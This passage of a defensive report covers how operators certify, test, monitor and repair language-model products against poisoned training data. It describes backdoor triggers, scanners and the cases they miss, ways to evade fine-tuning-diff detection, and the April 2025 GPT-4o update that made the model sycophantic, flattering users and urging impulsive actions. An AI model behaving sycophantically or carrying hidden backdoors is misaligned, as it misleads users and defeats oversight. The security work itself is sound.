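VaultGemma also performed much worse than ordinary models. It scored 39 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma scored 11 and the Gemma 3 model scored 40. Gemma 3's newer design may explain part of the gap, but Google itself compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

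### Certifying ordinary training

Researchers have also tried to certify a single model without adding noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for every parameter that must contain its final value, whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer to a question, no permitted attack can change that answer.

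Suppose each item's pull on one parameter lies between −1 and 1, and an attacker can replace two items in each batch of 100. Each replacement changes the average pull by at most 0.02, so the two together change it by at most 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker can shift the parameter by up to 0.004 in the first update. The honest items' pulls in the next update depend on the parameter's new value, so they are uncertain too. The range of values the parameter could have therefore tends to widen with every update.

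These calculations typically less than double the training time, but the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. The method assumes the attacker does the worst possible damage to every parameter at once, even if no single set of bad items could do that. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get useful guarantees, and their results were weaker when the model had many possible answers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that the bounds can become meaningless within a few updates and that earlier researchers had tested them only on small networks.

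Exact calculations avoid this looseness. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method that turns the whole process of unmodified training into one large optimisation problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently, and the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the model and the number of updates.

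### Certificates for language models

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that no token in the answer changes. *Validity* means that an attacker can't make the chatbot give a particular harmful answer, even if the wording changes in other ways.

Validity can be easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose the 250 models vote on the assistant's next action, with 180 voting to refuse a refund, 60 to ask for a receipt and none to grant the refund. An attacker could make asking for a receipt tie with refusing by changing 60 votes, but would have to switch 90 votes from refusing to granting to make granting the refund tie for first place. The answer is therefore stable against up to 59 changed votes and valid against up to 89.

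Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model that had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts. The median certificate was 249 items, or 0.5% of the data. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy, because measuring that would require a model fine-tuned on all the examples together.

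One graphics processor running the models in turn took 150 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 items.

Results on preference data were weaker. With 20 parts, the standard calculation certified the first token of 86% to 95% of answers against one changed item, depending on the model, but only 10% to 46% against nine. On average, about six tokens were stable against one changed item, fewer than most sentences contain.

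Voting can still help when the certificate no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, to make models mention chosen subjects such as Tesla. The attack's success rate varied widely and reached 49% against a single model, but it never exceeded 6% against the vote of 20 models.

These certificates apply only to the exact input the models received. If an attacker adds a trigger to a question, the operator needs a new certificate for the altered question, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. The certificates also cover only the data the operator divided. All 500 models began from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

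### Why frontier pretraining remains uncovered

None of these methods yet covers the pretraining of a leading language model. Partition and vote would require hundreds of separate pretraining runs, each on a small part of the data. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens into 250 parts would give each model 52 billion tokens, enough for about 2.6 billion parameters at the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter used in the 250-document experiment. The operator would have to run all 250 small models to produce every token, and together they might still be much less capable than one large model. Copies of a poisoned web page would also reach many parts unless the operator could recognise their common source.

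Differential privacy has at least worked for a whole pretraining run, but the resulting model was much less capable and the guarantee covered only a few sequences. The methods that track ordinary training work least well when training is long and there are many possible answers, and a language model chooses each token from tens or hundreds of thousands of options.

Certificates are more practical for narrow decisions. The support assistant's operator could train 50 small classifiers, each on a different group of writers, to decide only whether a customer qualifies for a refund. An ordinary language model could then write the reply. If the winning decision led by fewer than three votes, one writer might have been able to change it, so the operator could send the case to a staff member.

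## Testing the product, watching it and undoing damage

No certificate yet covers a whole chatbot, so the operator also has to test each new version. A *release gate* is a fixed series of tests that a version must pass before it goes to all users.

| Step | Bad data it can reveal | Bad data it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Careless work and untargeted poisoning | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the test |
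| Results by user group and topic | Gaps in coverage, and poison aimed at a tested topic | Faults in groups nobody listed |
| Comparison with the last release | Damage from data added since then | Faults the last release already had |
| Retraining without one contributor's data | The likely source of a known fault | Faults the tests can't measure |
| Search for backdoors | Some triggers and hidden behaviours | Unusual triggers, and attacks designed to evade the search |
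| Release to a few users | Faults in situations no test covered | Rare faults, and faults that users like |

### Tests before release

The operator's own staff should write the secret test set and decide the right answers. Neither vendors nor the engineers who prepare training data should see it. Users' ratings shouldn't determine the right answers, because an attacker can submit ratings.

An average score can hide serious faults in small groups. If the support assistant's test has 2,000 questions drawn at random from its customers, only about ten will come from the 500 screen-reader users. A version that got all ten wrong would lose at most half a point, which is less than the test's standard error of 0.8 points at 85% accuracy. The operator needs perhaps 200 extra questions for each group it cares about. But if it checks 20 groups at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that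 at least one will look worse by luck alone. It should therefore retest any group that looks worse with fresh questions before blocking a release.

Comparing two versions works best when both answer the same questions. Suppose that, on a test of 2,000 questions, the new version gets 60 wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong. Its score falls by one percentage point. If the versions were equally good, the 100 questions on which they differ should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of 10. The observed difference of 20 is therefore just significant at the 5% level. The same one-point fall would not be significant if each version had answered a separate set of 2,000 questions.

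Retraining without one contributor's data can show where a fault comes from, but it can also make an honest contributor look responsible. The German backdoor planted through lists of numbers needed both poisoned and clean lists, so leaving out either supplier's lists would have removed it.

These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor unless someone happens to include the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that the models' scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. But some scored very differently on a test of truthfulness, which is a reason to look at each test separately.

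### Searching for backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files.

1. Give the model just the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write whatever follows, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples.
2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
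3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that behave most like triggers. A model tends to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its normal answer.
4. Check whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner often succeeds without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

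The researchers also tested two methods from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
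| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than in their original papers. The scanner's lead over BAIT on the two larger models amounts to about one model in 12, so it could easily be chance. ICLScan also requires knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Microsoft (2026) recommends its scanner as only one of several defences. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of its own.

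Their alternative is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't set it off. The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. One had a backdoor that responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, so an operator would know where to look.

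A meaningless string of characters has no related topics, so this method is much weaker against that kind of trigger. The researchers also included a few topics close to the triggers, which a real operator might not think of. They argue that an attacker can't evade the method without ruining the backdoor, but their results only partly support this. In one test, the Harry Potter prompts dropped to 31st place but the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker.

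An operator that does its own fine-tuning can compare the model before and after. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns such differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top. The paper's best method, which compares parameters, placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. All 12 used models made from the same 4-billion-parameter base. The researchers also knew which word to look for, so the score measures how useful the lists are, not how many backdoors an operator would detect.

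Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to evade every method they tested. The evasions require control over how the model is trained, which a vendor's writer doesn't have. The publisher of a pretrained model does have it, but a backdoor in that model would be present both before and after the operator's fine-tuning, so comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal it even without these evasions.

An operator that knows which behaviour it is worried about can search for an input that causes it. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to produce the behaviour. None recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A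 real operator would have to guess it, and even a two-token trigger made from 24,000 tokens has 576 million possibilities. Many backdoored models also became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful clue that a model has a backdoor.

An operator that can only chat with a model has less information to work with. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. If attempts were independent, about 137 would give a 95% chance of finding a trigger. But two of 1,185 attempts on clean models gave false alarms, and at that rate 137 attempts would falsely flag a clean model about 21% of the time.

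The final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, stresses the need for redundant defences (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). This is sensible because these searches fail for different reasons. But none of them is designed to find a preference that needs no trigger, and the audits of the Phantom Transfer models mostly failed to identify the planted preference.

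### Releasing to a few users first

In a *staged release*, a small random share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Both groups have to use the product over the same period, so that an event such as a courier strike affects both equally.

The number of users required depends on the size of the fault. If a share *p*₁ of users complain about the old version and *p*₂ about the new one, each group needs about

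*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.02176 / 0.000004, or roughly 43,000 users in each group.

| Complaints rise from 1.0% to | Users needed in each group |
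|---|---|
| 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 3.0% | 760 |

Two groups of 43,000 would take up 86% of the support assistant's 100,000 accounts, which is too many for a small trial. With groups of 1,000, the operator could reliably detect only a rise to about 2.7%, and with groups of 10,000, a rise to about 1.4%. The operator can start with 1,000 users to catch severe faults, then enlarge the group in stages to look for smaller ones. It should count the users who complain rather than the complaints, because one customer may send several.

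The operator also needs to decide beforehand what results will make it stop the release. If it checks the figures ten times at even intervals and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. It can reduce that chance by planning fewer checks or setting a stricter threshold for each. One confirmed case of a serious fault, such as the assistant revealing another customer's address, should stop the release without a statistical test.

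A staged release is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger, so some monitoring has to continue after release. In 2024, Anthropic tested simple classifiers that use a backdoored model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Anthropic planted these backdoors itself, so the classifiers may do worse on a real attacker's. With millions of conversations, even a very low false-alarm rate would also produce many alarms for staff to check.

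### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A product can also get worse without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

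OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so generally. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

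Before the update's release, automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, yet its release tests didn't measure it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

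By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable.

A bigger trial probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to seek. Asking 43,000 users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether it was deserved. The operator needs at least one test that the model can't pass by pleasing the user. For the support assistant, staff could pose as customers who wrongly insist that the refund period is 90 days, and check that the assistant politely corrects them. Testing the changes one at a time wasn't enough either, because the harm seems to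 have come from combining them.

OpenAI said behaviour problems could block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its trials, give more weight to expert testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said that in future it would announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations.

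### Repairing a released product

Suppose customers discover that the support assistant grants any refund if the request contains a certain odd phrase. The operator can respond in five steps.

1. *Confirm the fault.* Reproduce it on a private copy, try other wordings and test the previous version. Check the assistant's stored memory and the documents it looks up, because the fault may not be in the model.
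2. *Freeze intake.* Stop accepting data from the suspected source, including any linked accounts, but keep what it has already sent as evidence.
3. *Trace the data.* Use the provenance record to find everything the source supplied and every model trained on it.
4. *Roll back.* Restore the last version without the fault, together with the system prompt and memory that went with it.
5. *Retrain or unlearn.* Remove the bad data's influence, then put the repaired model through the whole gate again, with the odd phrase added to the tests.

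If the fault is costing money or putting people at risk, the operator should roll back to an earlier version as soon as it has confirmed the problem. A rollback is fast only if the earlier version is ready to run, and it doesn't help if that version also learned from the source of the fault.

Tracing is harder when nobody knows the source. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training item contributed to a particular answer, but Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced ones couldn't reliably link a bad answer to the poisoned data. A slower method is to retrain without half of the suspected contributors, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the group that seems responsible. If one of the vendor's 300 writers is to blame, this takes about nine training runs. The method can fail if several writers each supplied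 part of the poison, because each half may then contain too little to cause the fault.

Retraining from scratch completely removes the influence of any data left out, but the remaining data may still contain poison. If the operator identifies 80% of a writer's 250 poisoned items, the other 50 stay in the training set, and 50 were enough for one of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier. Discarding all 2,000 of that writer's items is safer and removes only 0.2% of the assistant's data.

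### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of chosen items from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model, which was used to judge film reviews.

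No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an untargeted attack on 2.5% of its training images.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its old answers on the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
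| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Three other methods | 10%, the same as guessing |

SCRUB and further training on clean images both worked fairly well here, although the paper says that SCRUB completely failed against this kind of attack. But further training typically failed to remove targeted poison, even when ordinary accuracy stayed high, so an operator that checked only accuracy would have thought the model was repaired. A standard test of unlearning, which is meant to detect whether an item was in the training data, also missed many failures.

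Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned items change a model more than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more training. The change may also lie in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. They found support for both explanations in much simpler models.

Later work hasn't produced a dependable general method. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the conditions. In *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), further training on clean images left a backdoor's success rate at 100%. Potion, another method, cut it to 2.3% with little loss of accuracy when 2% of the images in one dataset were poisoned. With 10% poisoned, Potion removed the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy from about 96% to 18%. On another dataset, Potion worked at both levels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*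 (2026) reports that existing methods quickly get worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

Removing a backdoor works better when the operator knows the trigger and can train the model against it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied language models that fill in a text's missing words in several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its method finds the trigger, then trains the model on 512 ordinary prompts to ignore it. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the models remained about as useful as before. This fits the earlier finding that a hundred well-chosen examples were far more effective against the German backdoor than general clean training.

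Some researchers are trying to do the same without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) finds that training a model to ignore one backdoor also removed others, and suggests that operators plant and then remove their own backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that this sharply reduced the success of unknown backdoors. The idea is promising, but an operator that doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't test whether the defense has worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training against a backdoor only made it harder to detect.

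### Training in separable shards

Retraining takes less computation if the operator plans for it in advance. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

1. As in partition and vote, train a separate model on each part of the data, here called a shard, and combine the models' answers.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy of the model before adding each slice.
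3. To remove an item, go back to the copy saved before its slice was added, and retrain only that shard from there.

Suppose the support assistant's operator uses 50 equal shards of ten slices each, and training time grows in proportion to the data. Retraining one shard takes 2% of the original work. Later steps take longer because they use more data, so starting from a saved copy reduces this only to about 1.4% on average. If the bad data are in the last slice, the operator repeats only 18% of that shard's training, or about 0.4% of the total. It therefore makes sense to put data from new and less trusted contributors in the last slices.

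*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the saving disappears if the bad data are spread across the shards. Grouping the data by contributor, as for certificates, keeps each writer's items in a single shard. But the vendor's writers would still be spread across all the shards, so removing all the vendor's data would mean retraining every model.

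Like partition and vote, SISA reduces accuracy and requires more computing. An operator that needs a single large model can still train in slices, starting with its most trusted data and saving a copy of the model before adding each riskier source. If the developer's 20,000 items came last and turned out to be bad, the operator could return to the copy saved just before them. But the order of training can affect quality, so the operator should compare this model with one trained on mixed data before adopting the scheme.

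## Making the case that the system is good enough, and dividing responsibility

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. It also sets out the doubts that remain. However many inspection reports and test results an operator has, it still needs the argument, because the same evidence can support one claim well and another badly. For example, a clean sample of 300 items supports a claim about careless mistakes much better than a claim about poisoning.

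The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build such a case for systems such as self-driving cars. Data management is the third of its six stages. *Practical guidance*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, explains that training data in effect encode what the developers want the model to do, so any assurance argument must address the data explicitly.

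The data stage starts from safety requirements that the operator has already set. Suppose the support assistant's company sells rechargeable batteries, and the assistant must never advise a customer to charge a damaged one. The operator would then take four steps.

1. *Turn the safety requirement into data requirements.* The training set might need 500 questions about swollen, dented and wet batteries, with answers approved by a safety engineer.
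2. *Produce the data for training and testing, and justify the choices.* The operator would explain why 500 questions should be enough and where the test questions came from.
3. *Analyse whether the data meet the requirements.* This might reveal that only 12 of the questions concern wet batteries.
4. *Write the argument, including assumptions, compromises and uncertainties.* One assumption might be that customers describe damage in much the same words as the vendor's writers.

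AMLAS's objectives for this stage don't mention attackers, so the operator should add its own data requirements about poisoning. For example, it could require that no writer supplies more than 25 of the 500 battery answers.

### A short case for the support assistant

Suppose the operator wants the assistant to answer customers' questions and decide on small refunds, while staff handle everything else. The table lists one claim for each source of data, with invented results.

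| Data | Claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Fewer than 1% of items are defective, and no single writer can change a refund decision | 126 defects in 18,000 sampled items; 50 refund classifiers trained on different groups of writers | Several writers could work together |
| User | Hostile ratings from 1,000 accounts can't change what the assistant says about company policy | A trial model trained with 5,000 hostile ratings answered 300 of 300 policy questions correctly | A real attacker might use better ratings or more accounts |
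| Developer | Neither the pretrained model nor the developer's dataset contains a backdoor that could cause serious harm | Matching hashes, a successful rebuild of the dataset and a clean backdoor scan | The operator doesn't know what data the pretrained model learned from |

A sample and a rule for refunds support the vendor claim. The defect rate estimated from the sample is 0.7%, and the true rate is very likely between 0.6% and 0.8%. Staff decide any refund where the classifiers' lead is under three votes, so one writer can't change the result. Battery advice doesn't have this protection and depends on the sample alone. If reviewers recognise only one poisoned item in ten, they had a 47% chance of missing all 250 poisoned items in a delivery of 600,000.

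For the user claim, the operator argues that it uses ratings only to adjust tone and length, and accepts at most five per account. The operator still needs the trial, because a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, including the facts. With 300 correct answers out of 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but this estimate applies only to the attack the operator tried.

The developer claim is the weakest, mainly because of the pretrained model. Matching hashes don't show that the model is safe, and a clean scan is only partly reassuring. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of fixed-reply backdoors in tests, so if the operator thought there was a 1% chance of one, a clean result would reduce this to about 0.12%. A 1% chance of a backdoor that the scanner can't detect would stay at 1%.

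The vendor claim also depends on the pretrained model if the 50 refund classifiers began as copies of it. The operator could avoid this dependence by training the classifiers from scratch.

Suppose the operator is 95% confident in each of the vendor and user claims and 70% confident in the developer claim. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 63%. More inspection of vendor data might raise confidence in that claim to 99%, but the combined chance would rise only to 66%. Raising confidence in the developer claim to 90% would bring it to 81%. These percentages are guesses, but they can help the operator decide where more work would be most useful.

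Limiting what the model can do may be the best way to strengthen the developer claim. If the customer database returns only the logged-in customer's records, even a backdoored assistant can't look up another customer's address. Ordinary software could display a warning written by the safety engineer whenever a customer mentions a damaged battery.

### What standards and official guidance ask for

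A *process requirement* states what the operator must do, such as inspect 300 items from every batch. Evidence about results is what the operator found, such as 126 defects in 18,000 items. An operator can follow a process perfectly and still have bad data, so an assurance case needs both.

ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), a draft European edition of the second part, covers how to measure and report data quality. It is meant for organisations with their own data quality objectives, so the support assistant's operator would still have to decide whether a defect rate of 0.7% is acceptable. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality, but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) adds a framework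 for carrying out data quality work, including the labelling of training data.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is more useful for thinking about attackers. The OECD notes that it pairs each category of attack with possible defences and assesses their limitations. NIST intended it to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. An operator can use the taxonomy to check whether its assurance case has overlooked a kind of attack, but not to prove that its defences work.

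NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its ten recommended practices include signing datasets, keeping an append-only provenance record, controlling access and regularly reassessing risks. It also advises operators to retest a system whenever they add new data or user feedback, and organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it for now. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure to review it.

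The agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate stating that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign one, so a certificate is more useful if it also describes the supplier's checks and their results. The agencies recommend something similar for filtering, which they call "a best-effort endeavor" because nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

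Some of the agencies' guidance needs qualifying. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but clean data gave little protection against a backdoor in the 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, and made the backdoor stronger in the experiment with number lists. They also suggest that gradual changes in performance probably come from changing conditions, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. However, a courier strike can change the support assistant's results overnight, and a backdoor may not change them until someone uses the trigger.

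### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires data quality and resistance to poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's support assistant is probably not high-risk, but a similar system that screened the shop's job applicants probably would be.

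The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

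The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official copy of the data rules with the 2026 changes marked, requires datasets to suit the system's purpose and be representative enough for it. They must also be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible", so a dataset with a few wrong labels can still comply. The Commission's summary on the same page omits that qualification, but the summary isn't legally binding. The operator's data management must also cover where the data come from, how they are labelled, what is missing and whether they could lead to discrimination.

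Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A vendor's writer is authorised to submit data, so an operator could argue that this phrase doesn't cover a malicious writer. However, the sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, and the operator would be unwise to rely on that argument.

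Systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these loops can change the data a model encounters. If the support assistant serves screen-reader users badly, they may stop using it, and the next round of training would then include even fewer of their ratings.

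The 2026 changes may make it easier to investigate this problem. A new Article 4a allows operators of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. Records of who uses a screen reader may count as sensitive because they could reveal a disability. Operators may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

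An operator that plans to retrain regularly should say so at the start. Under Recital 128 of the Act, changes from continued learning don't require a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment. For example, the operator could specify that user ratings may change tone and length but not decisions.

Neither article states how accurate a system must be or how many malicious contributors it must withstand. European standards are supposed to supply more detail, but many are still in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. It lists a standard on quality management for the AI Act as published. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, which will define measures of dataset quality, was still a draft in July 2026. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21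 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) reports that the draft leaves poisoned data and labels to a separate cybersecurity standard. An operator that gives the two standards to different teams should have someone consider both, because a filter that removes poisoned data can also reduce the dataset's coverage.

A high-risk system can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions of a separate EU law on the security of digital products. That may be enough legally, but the assurance case would still need tests with poisoned data.

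### Who pays if bad data cause harm

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover many more AI systems than the high-risk rules do and take effect sooner. They treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products released before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

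A person who claims compensation has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Most of the support assistant's likely mistakes fall outside it. A customer couldn't use it to claim for a wrongly refused refund, or for an address leak that caused no other damage, though contract or data protection law might help.

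Suppose one of the vendor's writers poisons a batch so that the assistant tells customers that swollen batteries are safe to charge, and a customer is burned in the resulting fire. The operator counts as the assistant's manufacturer even though it gives the assistant away. If a court finds the assistant defective, the operator can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the writer, because a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

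The vendor may be liable too, since the directive also covers the maker of a defective component. A component can be any intangible item integrated into a product. That arguably includes a batch of training data, but the definition doesn't mention training data, so courts will have to decide. A pretrained model is easier to classify because it is software. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an operator that builds on a hobbyist's model can't expect the hobbyist to share the cost.

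Suppose the assistant learned the dangerous advice from users' hostile ratings after its release. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They can't do so if the defect comes from a software update under their control, so an operator that retrained the assistant on the ratings and released the new version would still be liable. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The users who submitted the ratings aren't liable under the directive, though national law might allow claims against them. If the burned customer was one of them, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

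The operator's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the assistant was under the operator's control. The test is objective, so lacking the money or staff to look is not enough. Published methods for finding backdoors could make the defence harder to use, and member states may also exclude it in some cases.

Good records help the operator defend itself. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product is defective if the operator fails to do so. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The operator may rebut these presumptions, but would struggle without a provenance record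 and saved test results. People can bring claims for up to ten years after a product's release, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear, so the operator needs to keep the records that long.

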